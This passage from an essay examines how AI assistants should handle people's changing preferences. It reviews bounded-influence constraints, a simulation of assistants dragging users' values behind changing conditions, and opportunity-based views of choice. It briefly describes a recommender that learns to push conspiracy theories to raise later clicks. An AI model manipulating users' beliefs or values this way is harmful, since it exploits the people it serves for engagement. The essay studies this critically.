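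This proposal handles Bob's case better than most of the eight rules. A good assistant wouldn't set out to convert him, even if he would thank it later, because that isn't an acceptable way to treat someone. It might remind the woman who wants fast food of her earlier request and then let her decide. But the proposal helps less if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and asks for more, because respecting his values then conflicts with looking after his interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should allow values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, and they admit that it isn't obvious which ways qualify. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards, so their answer depends on an agreement that hasn't been reached.

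### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their paper offers a mathematical framework but no experiment. They start from three claims: people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values; all the layers change; and people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI. It follows that an assistant can't avoid influencing people, so they think designers should govern its influence instead of trying to remove it. The system should improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, within five constraints:

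- It shouldn't set the person's wants, goals and values against each other.
- The person should be able to endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- It should shift their preferences only by a limited amount, both at each step and in total.
- It shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

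The second constraint alone doesn't protect Bob, because he would look back as a conspiracy theorist and approve. The fourth protects him if the theories are false. It wouldn't protect the poet, because his assistant doesn't need to tell him anything untrue.

The third constraint compares a person's preferences at each step with what they would have been under some baseline policy. If Δₜ is the difference at step *t*, the designer sets two limits, δ and *B*, and requires

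Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Σₜ Δₜ ≤ *B*.

The sum counts a shift once for every step it lasts. If *B* is 100, a 10-point shift that fades after five steps uses half the budget, while a lasting one-point shift uses all of it in a hundred steps. A good music teacher could therefore exceed the limit when a passing craze would not. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education the baseline could be a human tutor instead of no intervention. This would solve the problem with the teacher, but how much influence is too much would then depend largely on the choice of baseline.

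They don't specify the baseline, the limits or the measure of difference, and they acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgements. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already heading towards addiction or violence. Their framework clarifies what designers need to decide but leaves designers to make most of those decisions.

### What if assistants hold people back?

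An assistant that learns only from someone's past could also keep that person from changing. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated this with a thousand people who each had a personal assistant. They represented each person's values as a point in a sixty-dimensional space. Another point stands for the values that work best in current conditions, and it moves as those conditions change. People's values move towards that point, towards their neighbours' values and towards their assistant's picture of them. The assistant keeps updating this picture, but the picture always lags behind the person.

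Leaving out neighbours and random variation, the equations for one person are

d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) and d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*).

Here *V* is the person's values, *M* is the assistant's picture of them, and *E* is the values that currently work best. The number α measures how strongly the assistant pulls on the person, *w* measures how quickly the person adapts, and λ measures how quickly the assistant updates. If *E* moves at a steady speed, *V* eventually follows it with a delay of (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps.

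With the researchers' usual settings of *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a person whose assistant has no pull (α = 0) is 20 steps behind. The delay grows to 40 steps when α is 0.1 and to 100 when α is 0.4. A faster assistant does less harm, since raising λ to 0.4 while α stays at 0.4 cuts the delay from 100 steps to 40.

The assistant's delay behind the person is 1/λ, or 10 steps with the usual settings, however hard it pulls. She therefore gets no warning, because the assistant seems to understand her as well as ever while both of them fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden change in conditions, people with weakly pulling assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly pulling ones remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. If society's norms depend on what people value, the same drag slows the norms too.

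The researchers propose that when a person is far from the values that work best, the assistant should influence them less and update its picture of them faster. In the simulation, this helps people recover. A real assistant would need a way to estimate those values, and the researchers say it would have to rely on indirect signals.

The main finding follows almost directly from the model's design. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people should move towards *E* and that the assistant pulls them towards their past, so a stronger pull is bound to make things worse. They acknowledge that the model can't distinguish good change from bad. If people around Bob were all becoming conspiracy theorists, an assistant that held him to his old values might protect him. The simulation is better evidence about how a delay could build up unnoticed than about whether assistants should help people change.

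Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's case. An assistant that served only a believer's initial values might never start such a conversation, although many people would think the conversation had helped the believer.

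### Protecting the opportunity to choose

Some economists would have the assistant stop trying to satisfy inferred values. Buchanan thought that people form their rankings of options as they choose. He wanted economists to study institutions that give people the most opportunity to choose for themselves and cooperate voluntarily. He worried that experts who treated preferences as separate from choices would set themselves up as judges of what people truly prefer.

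Behavioural economists find that irrelevant details, such as how someone presents the options, affect what people choose. Sugden thinks many of them then try to work out the preferences people would have acted on without such influences, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. He proposes instead to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people for voluntary transactions. On this view, people can demand the freedom to choose without first showing that it is good for them.

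Sugden is writing about economic institutions, but the idea also suits an assistant. The assistant could keep both the cello and the television available to Nora, answer her questions and help with whatever she chose. It wouldn't need to know whether her values had changed, or why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something similar for hard choices, and Kanwal and Tran do so for cases where the system is unsure what someone wants.

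The main difficulty is that people with every opportunity to choose can still be influenced in what they choose. A recommender could leave the whole internet available to Bob but put conspiracy theories at the top of every page. He would choose them freely, in the sense that nobody stopped him from choosing something else. An assistant can't avoid this influence by being neutral, because it has to mention some option first.

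Sugden replies that his case for opportunity doesn't depend on people having stable preferences, so evidence that context sways their choices doesn't undermine it. His book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) describes a person who treats her past, present and future choices as her own, whether or not her preferences stay the same. She could value having options even though she knows that the order of a menu will affect what she picks.

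This is a good reply to a planner who wants to take options away for people's own good, but a less convincing defence of whoever selects and presents the options. The opportunity criterion counts against an assistant that hides options, since an option people can't find gives them little opportunity. It gives much less guidance about flattery, emphasis or persistence, which leave every option in place. A shopper can also go to another shop, but someone who relies on one assistant for most of what they read may not notice what it has left out.

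Opportunities at different times can conflict as well. The woman who asked her assistant to refuse fast food wanted the opportunity to bind herself. If the assistant honours that request, she has fewer options later, but if it doesn't, she was never able to bind herself. Someone who cares only about opportunity still has to decide whether her earlier or her later choice matters more.

### When static preferences are good enough

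Most requests to an assistant raise none of these problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can reasonably treat someone's preferences as static when it deals with them for a short time and the task is fairly separate from their wider social life. They also think a single reward function can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to trade off price against quality or time against comfort. Someone who books a flight for next week, for example, will almost certainly still want to arrive on time when they travel.

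The evidence that personality and patience are fairly stable gives this approximation some support. Looking for change also has a drawback, because an assistant that treats every odd choice as a sign of new values will often be reacting to tiredness or a slip of the hand.

An assistant can sometimes safely assume that a person's preferences are static even when they change. Carroll and colleagues' definition of normative ambiguity implies that this is safe when the same action is best by every outlook the person might have, because the assistant then doesn't need to know which outlook is current. For example, Nora would want it to pay the electricity bill whether she was an accountant or a musician.

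The approximation becomes risky when the system can change the person. The system can still affect Bob's outlook even if its designers leave that outlook out of their model. A recommender trained on clicks over time can learn that showing someone conspiracy theories leads to more clicks later, without representing the change in that person. Kanwal and Tran therefore suggest that the safeguards should depend on how much influence a system has. Simple models may be enough for a flight-booking tool, whose influence is slight and brief, but a companion that talks to Nora every evening for years needs much stronger guarantees.
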